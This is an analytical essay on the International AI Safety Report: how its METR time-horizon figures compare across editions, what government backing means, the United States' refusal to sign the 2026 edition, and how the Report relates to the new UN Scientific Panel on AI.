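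The 27-hour horizon is for a 50% success rate. The summary of the 2026 edition gives no success rate for its half-hour figure, but it is most likely 80%. A forum user (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*) quoted METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes at 50% but 25 minutes at 80%.

The Report's own publications are also hard to compare on this point. The first key update, in October, used the 50% rate and reported a rise from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. A reader who then saw "half an hour" in February could easily conclude that AI had got worse.

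A rough conversion puts the February and November figures on the same scale. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and METR has found very similar growth trends at both rates. If the same ratio holds for the newest models, 27 hours at 50% corresponds to about five hours at 80%. On that estimate, the half hour in the 2026 edition had grown roughly tenfold by November, far less than 54-fold. This fits the finding by Kinniment and colleagues that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year, the normal interval between editions. At that rate, horizons would grow by almost half in the two months between the 2026 edition's cut-off for evidence and its publication.

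METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February, 17 days after the edition came out. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about five hours for the model that had led in January. Cotra did not take the estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

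Estimates for long tasks are uncertain because METR's earlier test set contained few such tasks, and METR warned that the set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer and harder set. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that uncertainty about human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon.

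The horizons are also weak evidence of how agents would perform in ordinary jobs. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria for success. Agents do worse on messier work. The human times also come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who already knows it.

Multiplying a time horizon by ten does not always require the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily, so going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder than going from three minutes to 30. Much of the improvement that the 2026 edition reported, from under ten minutes to about half an hour, was within the easier range,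 while the improvement since then has been in the harder range.

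## What government backing means, and the United States' refusal in 2026

### What a nomination commits a government to

The press release for the 2026 edition suggests more government support than the edition's disclaimer does. According to the release, carried by PR Newswire, the panel backs the Report. At least one news report described this as backing by the countries and organisations that nominate the panel's members. In the disclaimer, Bengio and colleagues state that the Report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported its development, or even those of the Chair.

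The two statements are compatible on a close reading. The press release names the panel, not the governments, as the backer. The disclaimer says that governments supported the Report's development, which is different from agreeing with its content.

A government that joins the panel takes on few obligations. Under the UK government's rules of February 2024, it names one person to attend meetings and comment on drafts. The rules do not require it to contribute money, and they include no step for it to sign or endorse the finished text. The panel member, rather than a ministry, is responsible for promoting the findings at home.

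A country can count as taking part without having a member on the panel. In July 2025, the UK government said the panel consisted of representatives from 30 nations, although Australia and the Philippines had not yet named anyone.

The UK government has also played down what governments contribute. On its page for the January 2025 report by Bengio and colleagues, it wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This is true if "influence" means control. But about half of the panel's members were serving officials whose job was to comment on the content, and Ireland's member said the writers had acted on his country's objections.

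Backing therefore means that a government accepts the exercise as legitimate and lets its name appear on the result. This is a modest commitment, but it has some political value, since a government that thought the listing meant nothing would have no reason to refuse it.

### The US refusal

The United States took part for about two years. Its first member, Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, was on the panel from 2024 and still appeared in the January 2025 report. The writers finished that report under President Biden, and the UK published it nine days after President Trump returned to office. The new administration kept the seat at first, and Abby Warren, also of the Commerce Department, held it in July 2025.

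American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition, but the United States declined to sign the final version, as Bengio confirmed when it came out on 3 February 2026. The other 29 countries on the July 2025 list appear in the final version.

It is unclear what "signing" involved, since the rules do not mention it. Most likely, the Secretariat asked each government whether it was willing to be listed, and the United States said no.

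The United States left rather than use its right to print an objection, which would have shown readers what it disputed. Its comments on the drafts are also unpublished, so readers can't tell whether the edition contains changes it asked for.

The reason for the refusal is unknown. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. The United States may have objected to the content, or it may have been retreating from international agreements in general. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

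The United States' behaviour at the UN the following week supports the second explanation. On 12 February, the General Assembly voted on the 40 members of a new body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel). The UN (2026) reported that the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the body a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Secretary-General António Guterres called the result "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

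The Report is not a UN project, so the complaint about the UN's mandate cannot explain the refusal to back it. But the American delegate also warned against attempts to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. An administration worried about that could distrust any international body that studies AI risks, even one that is not allowed to recommend policies.

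The timing also suggests a general change of policy. In August 2025, a month after Warren appeared on the list, the United States let the General Assembly create the UN Scientific Panel by consensus. By mid-February 2026 it had opposed that panel's appointment and left the Report. This evidence is circumstantial, though, and the administration could also have disliked the Report's findings.

The United States still took part in some international discussions of AI, and in July 2026 it joined the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, though only at working level. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a speech there in which Katie Strickland, a White House science and technology adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth.

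The Report lost little expertise when the United States refused to back it. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped to write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among its reviewers. The greater loss is political, because the US government has the most direct power over these companies and no longer has an official whose role includes promoting the findings.

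China kept its seat despite its rivalry with the United States, but this does not show that it shares the Report's priorities. At the UN vote in February, the Chinese delegate wanted the new panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue". The 2026 edition of the Report had just dropped its section on the global AI divide. Being listed commits a government to so little that China could accept it without agreeing with the Report's choice of subjects.

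### The Carnegie criticism

Researchers had asked who should back such a report long before the United States left. In July 2024, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, held a workshop on the subject. A month later, in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) called the interim report the most significant step yet towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI. But they thought the report's scope was too narrow, its group of participants too small and its mandate too short for a lasting institution.

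The mandate has been the easiest problem to fix. It initially covered one year, and the Report has continued well past that. But the Report still lacks the permanent home and long-term funding that Pouget and colleagues wanted.

Participation has widened only slightly. Pouget and colleagues objected that only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, took part. The OECD has joined since then, and the reviewers of the 2026 edition included the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia. But no new country has joined the panel since the interim report, and one has left.

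They also complained that the UK had set the rules unilaterally and given the Chair full editorial control. The UK government's page for the January 2025 report describes the rules as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". Both accounts may be right. The government published the rules on the day it announced the panel, so members could have accepted them without much part in drafting them. The Chair's editorial control has not changed.

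Another criticism was that the writers could use only published sources, while much of the best data on advanced AI belongs to companies. Pouget and colleagues proposed that trusted intermediaries collect this data and anonymize it before passing it on. Companies now review drafts, but they can do so without sharing any data.

Pouget and colleagues pointed out that the Report ignored AI's benefits and left out systems that already affect many people, such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms. The 2026 edition has an even narrower scope.

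Yet the narrowing fits their own proposal. They argued that no single body could be fast, scientifically independent and acceptable to all governments at once, because involving more governments slows the work and makes it more political. They therefore recommended two reports. Governments would negotiate a broad one at the UN over a cycle of several years, much as they do at the IPCC, and independent scientists would write a narrow one on advanced AI at least once a year. Two of the paper's 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, later joined the writing group for the 2026 edition.

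### The UN Scientific Panel

The UN did create a broad assessment, but not the kind that Pouget and colleagues recommended. The experts on its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI write the report themselves, and governments do not negotiate the text. According to the panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places. Guterres proposed the final list, with no more than two people of any nationality, and the General Assembly appointed them.

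| | Expert Advisory Panel | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 32 in the 2026 edition | 40 |
| Selection | Each government or organisation names its own | Open call, then appointment by the General Assembly |
| Status | Nominees of governments and organisations | Experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Term | None set | Three years, to February 2029 |
| Main task | Comment on drafts | Write the report |
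| Final say | The Chair | The members, who seek consensus |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |

In March 2026, the members elected Bengio as co-chair with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. As co-chair, Bengio has less power than he has over the Report. He explained the sign-off procedure to the General Assembly in June, as the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records. At the end of the writing period, each member reads the whole text and decides whether to sign off on it. A member who refuses can have the disagreement noted at the end of the text but cannot block publication. No member refused in the first round.

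Ressa told the same meeting that agreement among 40 scientists has a drawback, because it pulls the text towards the centre. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The Report's Chair does not need anyone's agreement, so he can include more contested findings, but readers then have to trust his judgement more.

Members who serve in a personal capacity do not speak for their governments, but they keep their other ties. The UN Scientific Panel's *Panel Members* lists employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. When Ukraine abstained in February, it expressed a serious reservation about the Russian member's links to state institutions. The Expert Advisory Panel has the reverse problem, with many government officials and hardly anyone from large technology companies. UN panel members must disclose their conflicts of interest,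 and Ressa said they do so continually.

Independence also depends on whose evidence the members use. Tech Policy Press's *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report* criticises the UN experts for relying heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, even though the experts warn that developers test their own systems. The Report is open to the same objection because its findings on biological weapons, for example, draw on companies' tests of their own models.

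UN backing does not mean that countries agree with the findings either. The 117 countries voted for a list of people nearly five months before there was a report, and the UN does not review or approve the text. But because the vote was public, the United States had to explain its opposition, whereas it never had to explain leaving the Report.

### How the two bodies divide the work

On paper, the Report covers risks at the frontier of AI, and the UN Scientific Panel covers those and nearly everything else. The UN Scientific Panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, has findings in seven areas, including health and education, the economy, human rights and child safety. In its press release, the panel promises a first comprehensive report in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), which will be discussed at a second Global Dialogue in New York that May.

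In practice, the two overlap a good deal. The preliminary report mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also describes what the Report calls the evidence dilemma. In September, the UN experts published their first thematic brief, on the risk of losing human control over AI agents, and announced it in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The Report's 2026 edition also has a section on loss of control.

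At the June meeting, the UK delegate asked how the UN experts would avoid duplicating existing work "such as the International AI Safety Report". The UK hosts the Report's Secretariat, so its question suggests that the boundary between the UN experts' work and the Report was not yet settled.

The two bodies also share people. Besides Bengio, Balaraman Ravindran sits on both panels. Two other members of the UN Scientific Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the Report's 2026 edition. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, coordinates the UN Scientific Panel's secretariat.

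Pouget and colleagues recommended sharing advisers and staff to help each body use the other's work, but they also warned against too much entanglement. When both bodies issue the same warning, governments should not treat it as two independent confirmations, because some of the same people are involved in both.

The narrow report's main advantage was meant to be speed, but the UN experts have narrowed the gap. Their September brief dealt with an incident from that summer, as a key update might have done. The Report still has the advantage of a writing team that works only on frontier risks. The Report would also be easier for the United States to rejoin, since a government can nominate a panel member without a vote or a public change of position on the UN.

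### Who runs the Report

The UK still ran the Report when the 2026 edition came out. Under the 2024 rules, the Secretariat was to explore options for later reports and, if possible, announce a plan before the second publication. In January 2025 the UK government promised to provide the Secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a permanent home, but it gave no deadline and did not explain how they would choose.

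The British government has since withdrawn its web page for the January 2025 report and directed readers to a separate website, where it said future reports would appear. The change of website makes the Report look less like a British government publication, but did not give it a new host.

Pouget and colleagues assessed three possible hosts in 2024, and the American refusal has changed the case for at least two of them. They expected the network of national AI safety institutes to withstand political disputes because its few members were friendly governments that were unlikely to disagree dramatically, which is harder to assume now. The OECD had the strongest record of producing technical reports every year, and it has since contributed scenarios to the 2026 edition. But it generally works by consensus among its members, which include the United States but not China. Moving the Report to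 the OECD could give the United States a say over its future despite having left it, while making it harder for China to stay as an equal partner.

The third candidate, the International Science Council, brings together scientific organisations instead of governments. It looks better after 2026, because no government could block its work in the same way. Its weakness is funding, which it often raises project by project. Pouget and colleagues advised against giving the narrow report to the UN, which they thought would struggle to match the technical knowledge of the UK's institute. American opposition to the UN Scientific Panel is now another reason not to give the report to the UN.

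They also expected that the UK might have to carry on until another arrangement was ready. This keeps an experienced team in place, but a report with 29 nominating countries then depends on one government's willingness to staff it.
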